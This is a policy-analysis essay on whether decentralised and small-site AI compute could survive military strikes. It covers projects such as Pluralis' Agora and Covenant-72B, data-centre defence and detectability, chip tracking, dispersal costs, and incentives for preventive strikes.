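*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that came closer to using home computers. Their company, Pluralis Research, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days in May and June 2026. Pluralis split the model into seven stages so that each machine needed only enough memory for one. Each batch of text passed through one machine per stage, and the team compressed the data travelling between stages about 100-fold. The run used 330 outside machines, with about 60 connected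 at a time, and training continued while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

Most of the outside machines had consumer or workstation graphics cards, but few can have been ordinary home computers. Their median memory, not counting the card's own, was 504 GB, many times what a gaming PC has. Their median download speed was 703 megabits a second, and 22% used a data-centre card. Pluralis also supplied 44 machines of its own, and only those ran the first and last stages of the model. A single admissions service decided who could join, and the team saved its checkpoints in commercial cloud storage. The Covenant participants also exchanged their corrections through a cloud company's storage. Both projects therefore depended on ordinary data centres, though they used them much less than a conventional training run would.

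It is unclear who has trained the largest model in a decentralised run. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, said in a press release that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model eight months before Covenant-72B. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* gives the record to a 100-billion-parameter model from June 2026, which trained on 48 chips in five American data centres at about 65% of the usual speed. Both sources have an interest in the success of decentralised training. Parameter counts are also a poor measure of a training run, because a developer can train a large model very briefly. The latest run listed in Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, a 13-billion-parameter model in September 2026, was a test of the system and used only 62.4 billion tokens.

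Total computation is a better measure. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, or about 5 × 10^23 operations for Covenant-72B. The table compares this with Epoch AI's estimates of what larger networks could do.

| Training run | Operations | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis' 8.6-billion-parameter model | 3 × 10^22 | 16,000 times smaller |
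| Covenant-72B | 5 × 10^23 | 1,000 times smaller |
| 100 days at Folding@home's peak speed | 2 × 10^25 | 24 times smaller |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | |
| A network worth as much as Bitcoin's mining equipment | 3 × 10^27 | 6 times larger |

The bottom row shows that a very large scattered network is possible if people can make enough money from it. Epoch AI values Bitcoin's equipment at about $30 billion. A government could spend that much, but it would probably get more for its money from data centres unless it expected to lose them.

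Epoch AI found that the computation used in internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, in 2031, but Epoch doubted that the networks could keep finding enough machines. Covenant-72B supports that doubt, because its 5 × 10^23 operations fall within the range Epoch had already recorded for the largest internet runs up to the end of 2025. A year of 20-fold growth would have raised the record to about 10^25.

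### What does spreading out the training cost?

Machines spend time waiting for data, and each operation also improves the model less because the machines have been working from slightly different weights.

Pluralis mostly measured the first kind. Its network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s training a similar model. At that rate, a state would need about 1.6 times as much hardware to process the same text. The model learned almost as well as one Pluralis trained conventionally for comparison. In tests with smaller models, learning suffered once fewer than about 85% of the machines completed each round of averaging, but it recovered when the team removed the failing machines.

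The second kind of loss grows with the number of copies of the model in training. In experiments with DiLoCo, going from one copy to eight was like losing a third of the compute, so the developer needed 1.5 times as much to get the same result. If the same factor applied to every further eightfold increase, training with n copies would need

1.5^(log₈ n)

times the compute. For 10,000 copies this is about 6, as Epoch AI calculates. For ten million it is about 23. Applied to the ten million homes in the earlier example, that would reduce their million H100-equivalents to the equivalent of about 43,000 in a data centre. No one has tested the formula at anything like this scale, and each home card would have to hold its own copy of the model, so the true loss could be much larger. Splitting a model into stages, as Pluralis did, reduces the number of copies, but then more data has to travel between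 homes.

Some later training suits scattered machines better. Developers often improve a trained model by having it attempt many problems and reinforcing whatever led to correct answers. These attempts are ordinary inference, which separate machines can do without communicating. In INTELLECT-2, a project by the company Prime Intellect, the scattered machines making these attempts used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights.

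Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a system in which Macs make attempts at tasks and a single data-centre GPU trains the model on them. The GPU produces a new 9 GB version of the model roughly every ten minutes. Downloading each version on a typical connection of 100 megabits a second takes about as long, so Pluralis had to find a more efficient way to send updates. A state that had lost its data centres could probably use a similar system to improve the models it still had, but training a larger model from scratch would be much harder.

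A government that wanted to protect its training could also divide it among a few large sites instead of millions of small ones. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, averaging more than 800 megawatts each. Epoch expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they try this.

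### When is a model good enough?

Extra compute helps little with a task that a small model already does well and that involves a limited amount of work. If an army intercepts a million messages a day and each takes 500 tokens to translate, it needs 500 million tokens a day. A gaming card that writes 35 tokens a second produces about three million a day, so about 165 cards could translate everything. A rival with a gigawatt data centre could translate the messages faster, but once its translations were accurate, more compute would add little.

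The same is true of a drone that has to recognise a vehicle after jamming has cut its radio link. It needs a model small enough to carry, because it can't reach a better one in a distant data centre. Hazy Research similarly says resilience matters most where connections are unreliable or an enemy is trying to cut them, as in some military operations. If most of the AI that decides battles runs locally, a state could lose its large data centres and still fight nearly as well.

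Scale matters much more when success depends on being better or quicker than the other side. Suppose two states are searching for the same flaw in widely used software, one to exploit it and the other to repair it. If each state's chance of finding the flaw at any moment is proportional to the number of copies of an AI model it has searching, a state with ten times as many copies has a 10 in 11 chance of finding it first. A better model would improve its odds further. Weapons design and military planning are partly like this, because a design or plan that was good enough last month may fail once the enemy learns to counter it.

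An enemy can also make an easy task hard again. A drone that recognises today's vehicles might miss them after the enemy changes their camouflage. The drone's owner could retrain the model, which is so small that this might need only one server. But if the enemy's larger AI kept inventing new disguises faster than the owner could collect examples of them, the owner's model would always be slightly out of date.

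Small machines keep improving, but so does the frontier, so a state that relied on gaming cards would stay about a year behind. How much that matters depends on the value of the latest year's progress. Some military abilities may stay decisive for only a few months after they first appear, while others, such as good translation, stay useful for years. A year's lag also matters more when progress is faster. If the frontier gained 28 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of 14, a state a year behind would trail by twice as many points. That could happen if AI began to do most AI research, because a rival with large data centres would have far more chips to run AI researchers on.

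## Can large sites be protected, and can small ones be found?

A state that relies on large data centres to keep up with its rival must make them harder to destroy or replace them with smaller sites that an enemy would struggle to find. Owners began strengthening large sites after the March 2026 attacks in the Gulf, but most of the measures work better against a few drones than against an attack by a great power. Smaller sites can escape detection only if they are a small fraction of the size of today's campuses.

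### Why large sites are hard to defend

Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations says data centres are hard to protect because they are big, they can't move, and their systems depend on one another. A conventional data centre covers about 9,300 square metres. The UAE planned its main AI campus at 26 square kilometres, which would have a boundary of about 20 kilometres if it were square. Unlike the B-1 bombers that the United States moved out of Britain in October 2026, a campus can't be moved to safety.

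A data centre's computers stop if they lose power, cooling or network links. If each of these independently has a 90% chance of surviving an attack, all three survive 73% of the time (0.9³). A spare for each raises this to 97% if the spares also fail independently. Spares on the same site add less, because a single fire can destroy both the main generator and its spare. In the Gulf, firefighters had to shut off both the mains and the generators.

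Martin told Stokel-Walker that most industry security standards are about keeping intruders out. Dunton (2025), writing for a trade body of security companies that would benefit from higher spending, says physical protection often gets 5% or less of a data centre's construction budget, and sometimes under 1% at the largest companies.

### Air defence and stronger buildings

The UAE has gone furthest in redesigning a site for war. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, which cites unnamed sources, the five-gigawatt campus will probably become a network of data centres around the country. The plans include drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. The first phase, a $30 billion, one-gigawatt cluster, is going ahead near an air base that hosts American troops. Reuters could not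 find out how much the changes would cost or delay the project. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned.

Even good air defences struggle against large numbers of drones. If they stop 90% of drones, they have only a 12% chance of stopping all 20 in an attack. If they stop 99%, the chance rises to 82%. Interceptors are also scarce in wartime, and any that guard a data centre can't guard a city or a power station. The Atlantic Council (2026) says governments can give cloud sites priority for air defence and electricity by designating them as critical infrastructure, but doing so only moves the shortage elsewhere.

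A private owner can do less. Aviation law generally bars companies from jamming or shooting down drones without official permission, and some newer drones don't use control signals that could be jammed. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research group, suggests putting protective screens around generators and ventilation units, which would probably be cheap but would do little against a heavy missile.

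Russia has tried to force operators to protect their sites. The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* describes a decree of late August 2026 that lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure that its operators fail to protect adequately. Ukraine hit Yandex about six weeks later, too soon for the decree to have made much difference.

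CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* recommends that the United States deter attacks on data centres as well as on people. Threatening retaliation is easy, but Iran was already attacking American bases when it hit Amazon's data centres, so it might have ignored such a threat.

Emirati officials are also considering underground sites, with military and other sensitive data inside mountains. Companies in the United States, China and Europe already run data centres in old mines, bunkers and caves. CircleID's *The Kinetic Frontier* says the stable temperature underground would help with cooling, but the benefit would be small for a large AI site because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. A one-gigawatt site would have to get rid of about a gigawatt of heat continuously, and the surrounding rock would soon warm up. The site would still need cooling equipment,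 power lines and cables at the surface, and losing them would stop the computers. The rock would protect the chips, though, which are the hardest part for a country under sanctions to replace.

Digging also takes time. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that a one-year delay costs the owner of a typical 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less. If tunnelling added a year, the owner would lose about $550 million before paying for the tunnel.

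War already makes Gulf sites more expensive. In one estimate in the Carnegie paper, the price of war insurance rises nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. In the paper's scenario of a long war, with a year's delay, higher construction costs and high premiums, the return on a data centre in the UAE falls from slightly above the return in the US to 7.8% below it. The lower return might send some projects elsewhere, but it is a small drawback for a government that wants AI for its own security.

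### Copies and safer locations

Complete protection is unlikely, so Martin's recommendations focus on recovery. According to Mint's *Decoded*, an account of his analysis, companies can keep backups, spread their work over several sites and make sure they can reach important data from elsewhere. Governments may have to relax laws that keep data inside the country. Ukrainian companies use servers in the European Union, while Russia's strict rules limit similar options for Russian companies. A company that moved sensitive data abroad in an emergency might break the law.

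Data and model weights are cheap to back up, but spare computing capacity is expensive. To maintain full service after losing one of its n equal sites, a company needs 1/(n − 1) more capacity than it uses, which is 100% extra with two sites and 25% with five. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips can earn nearly $200 million a month, so leaving one idle would forgo a lot of revenue. The company could run experiments on the spare chips and stop them in an emergency, but an attack would then interrupt its research.

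Copies abroad also need working network links. Ukraine moved government data to foreign clouds in 2022, which protected it from missiles but left users dependent on connections that Russia could disrupt. War on the Rocks' *Gathering Clouds* recommends combining clouds in several regions with local computers that can take over if the links fail. Its author works for Microsoft, which would profit from the advice to use clouds in several regions, and discloses this.

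Governments can also influence where companies build. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, point out that where data centres are built in peacetime may determine the risk to civilians in a war, which is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues want AI sites far from cities. In Euronews' *Data centres are the new front line* (2026), a UN adviser says the strikes in Ukraine should make Europe rethink where it puts its AI infrastructure.

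Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that democracies fast-track approval of one another's projects and build a shared supply chain. They intend the coalition mainly to outcompete authoritarian states, but it would also put more of the allies' computing out of any one attacker's reach. The United States has about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute and the European Union less than 5%. Building in allied countries can be slow, however. A large data centre takes about 22 months from approval to operation in the UAE (not counting delays from the war), 24 in the United States, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Strict siting rules might make a company wait much longer for its computers. Distance also offers less protection than it used to, since Ukrainian drones can fly more than 1,000 kilometres.

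### Data centres in orbit

Some companies are exploring data centres in space. Mint says they face "substantial technical and commercial barriers". Cooling is one technical barrier. With no air or water to carry heat away, a satellite has to radiate it. A flat panel at 27°C radiates at most about 920 watts per square metre from both sides combined, so one gigawatt of computers would need at least 1.1 square kilometres of panels. Hotter panels could be smaller, but the chips would have to run hotter too.

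Data centres in orbit would be beyond the range of ordinary drones, but satellites follow predictable paths that other countries track, and several states have tested weapons against them. Repairs would also be very difficult. Orbital data centres are unlikely to hold enough compute to matter in a war in the next few years.

### What makes a large site visible?

Large sites are easy to find because they need so much power and cooling. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes several ways to detect them. Commercial satellites can pick out objects less than a metre across, including specialised cooling units, and infrared images can show the heat from the chips. Electricity records can reveal an undeclared site, and analysts can estimate how much computing it does from its energy use.

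Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. They cite an estimate that only about 500 data centres in the world exceeded 10 megawatts in 2023, so a site that size would have few others to hide among. Leaks, whistleblowers, spies and equipment suppliers can also reveal a site.

Epoch AI's map of data centres shows how much outsiders can learn from public records and satellite images alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch had located the sites of 15% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips it counted. By December 2026, the sites Epoch tracked held an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute. The rise must come partly from companies building bigger sites and partly from Epoch finding more of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking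 Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* builds on Epoch's work and describes the images as a valuable independent check on permits and company statements, which can't be relied on alone.

Epoch looks only for large sites, and most of those it has found are in the United States, where companies like to announce them. So 46% is probably a low estimate of what an intelligence agency could find in America, but it is a poor guide to what anyone could find in China. States can find more than the public can. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the Stargate site in the UAE, whose location had not been public. Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters.

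### At what size does a site blend in?

The clearest published estimate of the size at which an AI data centre becomes detectable is about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, reached it while studying how governments could enforce an agreement to limit AI. Their reasoning is mostly about cooling. A 10-megawatt AI data centre can fit into a building of 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A one-megawatt data centre has cooling that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's.

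The table lists their estimates and how long a site of each size would take to perform the 5 × 10^26 operations that Epoch thinks went into Grok 4. It also lists how many human-level workers the site could run if each worker needed 10^15 operations a second, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain.

| H100-equivalents | Power | How easy is it to find? | Time to repeat Grok 4's training | Human-level workers |
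|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Difficult to conceal even deliberately | 2 months | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable if nobody is hiding it | 19 months | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Similar to many ordinary buildings | 16 years | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 160 years | 100 |

The training times assume that every chip runs at full speed without a break, so real training would take longer. A site small enough to blend in is therefore a poor place to train a frontier model with 2025 methods. But if Carlsmith's figure were right and the software existed, the same site could run a useful number of AI workers.

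The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is limited. It comes largely from one open-source analysis, in which software sorted satellite images of buildings. The software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that four buildings are a tiny sample, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. False alarms are also a problem. If a country had 100,000 buildings of roughly the right size and the software wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have to investigate 1,000 buildings that were not data centres.

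Their estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, they think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site large enough for frontier training might escape notice entirely once it was running. Anyone watching would be much more likely to spot it during construction or maintenance.

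Better chips will lower the threshold by fitting more computing into a site of the same size and power use, because satellites and electricity meters don't reveal computing capacity. If a newer accelerator does the work of three H100s and uses two kilowatts including cooling, a 10-megawatt site holds about 15,000 H100-equivalents.

An inspector enforcing a ban has to find almost every site above the limit, since a single hidden one could break the ban. But an attacker trying to cut a rival's total compute can ignore a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, unless the rival has moved its most important research there. Such a site would hold less than 0.04% of the roughly 28 million H100-equivalents that the United States may have had at the end of 2026.

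### Tracking the chips

Governments could follow chips instead of looking for buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and updating the software built into chips so that the chips report their location. In the usual design, a server at a known place sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. This can show that a chip has left the country it was sold to, but not which building it is in.

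New chips are fairly easy to follow from the factory because so few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only three firms produce the fast memory for AI chips, and one, TSMC, does nearly all the advanced manufacturing. A register that began today would still miss chips already sold. Epoch matched 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China in general and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for one site nearly as big as the largest in existence. A million chips in one place would use enough electricity to be noticed, but they might well go unseen if spread over a thousand sites.

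Proposed agreements would monitor very small groups of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty, would start monitoring at 16 H100s. Together, 16 H100s use about as much power as two electric showers. The treaty would gather chips into declared sites, and inspectors would switch off any chips whose use they couldn't verify. It would also ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Covenant-72B, the model trained over the internet by scattered server farms, used about 5 × 10^23 operations, so its training would be legal but monitored.

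Satellites could not enforce a 16-chip limit, so enforcement would depend on chip records and informants. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect both to keep working if developers spread training over many small sites, but expect inspections for hidden sites to become less useful. Gaming cards are a bigger gap, because Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think governments could learn to verify AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but see severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI on board mobile devices such as weapons.

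An attacker could also use a register of chips to choose targets. Sharing one would reassure two governments that trusted each other enough to do it, but if relations broke down, each would have a good list of the other's sites. A government that expects a war therefore has reason to refuse, at the time its rival would most want to see the list.

### What dispersal costs the owner

Spreading computing out makes each strike less damaging even if the enemy can find every site. If the UAE divided its five gigawatts among ten sites of 500 megawatts, destroying one would destroy a tenth of its computing. All ten would still be visible from space. It would need 500 sites to get down to 10 megawatts each. Dividing the 28 million H100-equivalents in the United States into sites of 10,000 would take 2,800 sites, more than twice the highest estimate of the number of data centres above 10 megawatts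 worldwide in 2023.

Slower links between sites would hamper training modestly across a dozen large sites and severely across thousands of small ones. They would have less effect on running existing models.

Small sites also need more people and equipment for the same amount of computing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-gigawatt campus needs 400 staff, and that any site needs at least 40 to keep guards and technicians on every shift. A hundred 10-megawatt sites would then need at least 4,000. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* claims that splitting the Emirati campus multiplies energy use, security perimeters and cooling systems. The newspaper is celebrating the damage to an enemy and gives no figures. Its point about perimeters is sound, but its claim about energy is doubtful, since ten sites of 500 megawatts could each be very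 efficient.

The risk of theft is the hardest drawback to measure. Every site that runs a model has a copy of its weights, so thieves need to break into only one. If each site has a 0.1% chance of losing the weights in a year, independently of the others, the chance of a theft somewhere is about 1% with ten sites and 63% with a thousand. Small sites may also have weaker security. Security Magazine notes that some occupy a single floor of a city building, and that only a shared PIN code protects much of the equipment around data centres.

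Putting everything in one place doesn't guarantee its security either. South Korea merged its military computer centres into one to make them easier to manage, and North Korean hackers broke into it in 2016 and took about 235 gigabytes of classified files, according to an earlier essay in War on the Rocks. A single well-guarded site is harder to break into than the average small one, but an intruder who succeeds can take everything stored there.

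Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, so its owner can spread it as widely as the hardware allows. A state whose lead depends on secret weights has to choose between the risk of missile strikes on its machines and the risk of losing its lead if the weights are stolen. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that hackers who took a model could replicate it more easily and cheaply, create vulnerabilities in it and bias its outputs.

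## What would cheap local AI change about such a war?

If a state spreads its AI over many small machines, the AI is hard to destroy, but training is slower and the risk of theft is greater. Cheap local AI would therefore remove some of the reasons for bombing data centres. But it would not stop governments from fearing a rival's AI, and an attacker that could no longer destroy the AI might look for something else to hit.

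### What does frontier AI need large sites for?

The effect depends on whether frontier AI needs large sites for training, for running, or for neither.

| Large sites are necessary for | What a strike on them would achieve | What the rival would keep | Who might gain by striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and running | Stops new models and most AI workers | Weights, researchers, scattered chips | A state with little compute to lose |
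| Training only | Delays the next model | Its current AI, on fewer machines | A state that is behind, if its own training sites survive |
| Neither | Economic damage | Nearly all its AI | Nobody, as far as AI is concerned |

If frontier AI needs large sites both to train and to run, as it mostly does in 2026, a strike on those sites could achieve the purpose of a war over AGI for a while. The attacker's own sites would be just as exposed, but that matters less to a state with few of them. Suppose the leader has 70 units of compute, its rival has 10, and a project that could settle the contest needs 20. If each destroys 90% of the other's compute, the leader has 7 and the rival has 1. The leader still has seven times as much, but neither can run the project until it rebuilds, and the rival may prefer that to its old position.

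Suppose instead that training needs large sites but the finished model runs on ordinary machines. A strike could no longer take away the AI that the rival's army and factories already use, though fewer copies would be running. It could still delay the next model. A state eight months behind would catch up if it stopped the leader's training for eight months while continuing its own. If the leader retaliated, training would stop on both sides and the leader would keep its advantage. The leader might find war more tolerable, since its existing AI would survive. States are already close to this situation for tasks that a year-old model does well, because models that run on a gaming card trail the frontier by about a year.

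If neither training nor running AI needed large sites, bombing data centres would be like bombing any other industry, and it would have no chance of stopping AGI. But the fear of losing its AI would no longer keep a state out of a war over something else. Each government would also know less about its rival, because satellites can't photograph a training run spread over ordinary machines. This case has the least evidence behind it. Covenant-72B, the model trained over the internet by scattered server farms, used about a thousandth of the computation that went into Grok 4.

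### Eliminating a model and delaying a rival

To eliminate a trained model, an attacker has to destroy every copy of its weights. If the attacker destroyed only the machines able to run the model, the owner could run a surviving copy after finding another machine. Even after losing every copy, the people who trained the model could train it again if they still had their code, data and enough chips.

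AI models are easy to copy. The 525 GB file of a trillion-parameter model fits on a portable drive and takes 70 minutes to send over a one-gigabit connection. A 16 GB model for a gaming card takes about two minutes. If an attacker has a 99% chance of finding and destroying each copy, independently of the others, its chance of destroying every copy is 37% when there are 100 copies and about 0.004% when there are 1,000.

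The figures would be much better for an attacker whose rival kept only one or two copies of its model. Some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf lost their data for good because it existed only at the damaged sites. Careful cloud customers avoid this with backups, but a government that fears spies has a reason to keep its best model in very few places, which could make that model the easiest to destroy.

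One surviving copy of an AI's weights defeats an attempt to eliminate it, but doesn't replace any chips. Suppose a state has 100,000 AI workers and an attack destroys 99% of the machines they run on. If the weights survive anywhere, the state can restart 1,000 workers as soon as it has copied them to the remaining machines. It needs new hardware to restart the other 99,000.

An unfinished model works in much the same way. Developers save a copy of the weights at intervals during training. If an attack interrupts a 90-day run on day 60 and leaves a tenth of the chips, the developer can finish from the last saved copy in about 300 days instead of 30. Without a saved copy, it would have to start again and take 900 days. Backups reduce the delay a great deal, but the attacker still gains about nine months.

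### Are scattered copies like nuclear submarines?

Nuclear powers put missiles on submarines so that no first strike can destroy them all. Britain has four such submarines and has kept at least one on patrol since 1969. An enemy that destroyed every British air base and missile depot would still have to expect retaliation from the submarine it couldn't find.

Scattered copies of a model resemble nuclear submarines in one respect, since an attacker can't be sure of destroying them all. Hendrycks and colleagues list a "transparent ocean", in which AI reveals where submarines are, among the breakthroughs that could upset nuclear deterrence. Better tracking of chips could similarly expose hidden servers, though it would have to cover far more objects.

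Surviving copies of an AI couldn't retaliate on their own as a missile submarine can. They might help an army plan its response or find weaknesses in the enemy's software, but they would need people, drones or missiles to do physical damage. Many servers would also have to survive to matter, because each supplies only a few AI workers, whereas one submarine can destroy many cities. A submarine's missiles also stay dangerous for decades, while a model a few years old may be far behind the enemy's.

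Dispersed AI may resemble a missile shield, because both reduce the exposure that deterrence depends on. Under nuclear deterrence, each side is safe from attack because its own weapons would survive and the other side's cities are exposed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences, partly to keep their cities exposed. MAIM, the proposed regime of mutual sabotage, depends on AI projects being exposed in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, and they warn that even rumours of fortification could cause alarm. A state that could train and run its AI on scattered machines would escape the threat of sabotage without fortifying its data centres.

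Dispersing its AI would protect a state from being disarmed, which is usually stabilising, but would also let it pursue AI dominance without fear of sabotage. Which effect matters more depends on what the state does with its AI. A state that only wanted to keep what it had would frighten its rivals much less than one trying to build superintelligence in secret.

### Would a state strike before its rival's AI spread?

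If an attack will work this year but fail next year, a frightened government has a reason to attack now. Political scientists call the underlying problem a power shift. The philosopher Simon Goldstein explains in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that a state in relative decline can't trust a bargain made today, because its rival can demand better terms after growing stronger. He also cites research finding that fast shifts are more dangerous than slow ones because they leave less time to find allies, build up forces or negotiate.

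A government may lose the chance to strike before it knows whether it needs to. Suppose it thinks a rival's project has a one in three chance of doing it 300 units of harm and is otherwise harmless. War would do 40 units of harm, and a strike has a 60% chance of working. The government expects to know in a year whether the project is harmful, before any harm is done.

- Striking now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 40 = 20, where 100 is the expected loss.
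- If a strike would work just as well in a year, waiting is worth a third of (0.6 × 300 − 40), or about 47, because the government would attack only if the danger were real.
- If the rival's AI spreads in the meantime and the chance of success falls to 10%, a strike next year would gain 30 and cost 40. The government wouldn't attack, so waiting is worth nothing.

The government prefers to wait if its rival's AI stays in one place, but to strike at once if it expects the AI to spread, even though the project is probably harmless.

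This argument is weakened by the example's assumption that only the rival will have the AI. If the developer publishes the weights, the frightened state can download them too, so it has less to lose. The incentive to strike early is strongest when a rival's AI is secret and about to become small enough to hide.

The government also has to know that a strike could still eliminate the model. The weights may be in a dozen places within a day of the end of training, so such a strike probably has to come before training ends, after which only the chips are worth hitting.

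Capable AI has so far spread to small machines gradually. Goldstein notes that rational states may be able to avoid war over gradual shifts in power by adjusting their bargain as they go. A sudden shift, such as the discovery of an algorithm that runs human-level AI on a gaming computer, would in principle be more dangerous, but a rival might learn of it only afterwards, when a strike would be too late.

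The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and let it end without attacking the Soviet Union, although Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. This is only one case, but it is somewhat reassuring because no government is likely to get a much clearer opportunity to attack.

The opposite view is that dispersal removes the temptation to attack altogether. A government that expects a strike to fail has no reason to launch one, and a state whose AI would survive does not need to fire first in a crisis. This seems right once AI has spread, but not while it is spreading. The safest transition would be slow, with AI spreading on both sides at about the same time and neither government announcing a date. Ordinary commercial progress in small models comes fairly close to that. Burying data centres is much more conspicuous.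 Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it takes three to five times as long as normal construction, so a rival would have years to notice and attack.

### What would an attacker turn to instead?

Even if AI ran on scattered machines everywhere, they would wear out and become obsolete, so the supply of new chips would still matter. A government can restrict that supply without military force. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales of advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The threshold is equivalent to about 330 advanced Nvidia chips. A company renting slightly less could still fill about 40 servers with eight chips each, and eight such chips can hold a trillion-parameter model. The rule would therefore hinder large-scale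 training much more than running existing models.

In CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank's work on China, Janet Egan and Michelle Nie argue for controls further back in the supply chain. Controls on chips limit what China can buy today, they say, while controls on chipmaking equipment limit what it can produce for years. The strike simulation found the same difference between destroying installed chips and destroying the factories that make them.

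Controls like these may already have caused some delay. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models, recently three to six months behind the frontier, could fall nine months behind because of tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation. The estimate is a forecast, and part of the apparent gap comes from changes to the tests. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. By the calculation given earlier, a country that lost 90% of its data centres in an attack would, a year later, still be six months behind where it would otherwise have been. The extra three to six months in the forecast is not far from that, though the comparison is rough because one figure measures models and the other measures chips. The controls also carry a much smaller risk of war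 than an attack does.

A home computer stops in a power cut just as a data centre does, but it needs only about 600 watts, which a small generator can supply. Attacking the power grid to stop scattered AI would do far more harm to hospitals and homes than to the AI. Cutting the internet would stop scattered machines from training together, but each could still run the model it already had. Local AI also puts the machines where people live and work, which loses the benefit of building data centres far from cities. If an army used computers in an office block to analyse intelligence, its enemy could argue that the building was a military objective.

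Cheap local AI would spread out the machines but not the expertise, so researchers might become more important as targets. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to follow AI scientists' work and to blackmail insiders into sabotage. States have gone further against weapons programmes, as when Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. Civilian researchers don't lose their legal protection just because their work is important, and killing them wouldn't remove the models they had already trained.

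Stolen model weights are more useful when the model is small enough to run on a gaming card, because the thief can use it almost immediately without needing a data centre. A state that feared its rival's small model might therefore do better to steal it than to try to destroy it.

### The 2026 debate on open-weight models

A government could also try to stop capable AI from reaching small machines. Debate over this intensified in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 for anyone to download. It topped a popular coding leaderboard within a day, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), and the following day Xi Jinping urged a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source.

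Americans disagreed about what to do about such models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that two large companies oppose the simplest response, a ban. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* predicts that a ban would fail because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. It proposes that the government test Chinese models, publish the results, and use those results to decide which models American firms may host. It also proposes tighter controls on chips and distillation to make the next Chinese model harder to build.

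MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks a ban on models that fail safety tests could work. To a journalist's objection that published weights spread around the world "in minutes", he replies that most people get them from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a large company's cloud, and American law can reach both. A ban would therefore make dangerous models hard for ordinary users to find, as bans on other goods do. His argument is reasonable for crime and accidents, but it does little for a government worried about a rival state, which could keep its own copies and run them on its own servers. MacCarthy accepts that dealing with rival states would take international cooperation.

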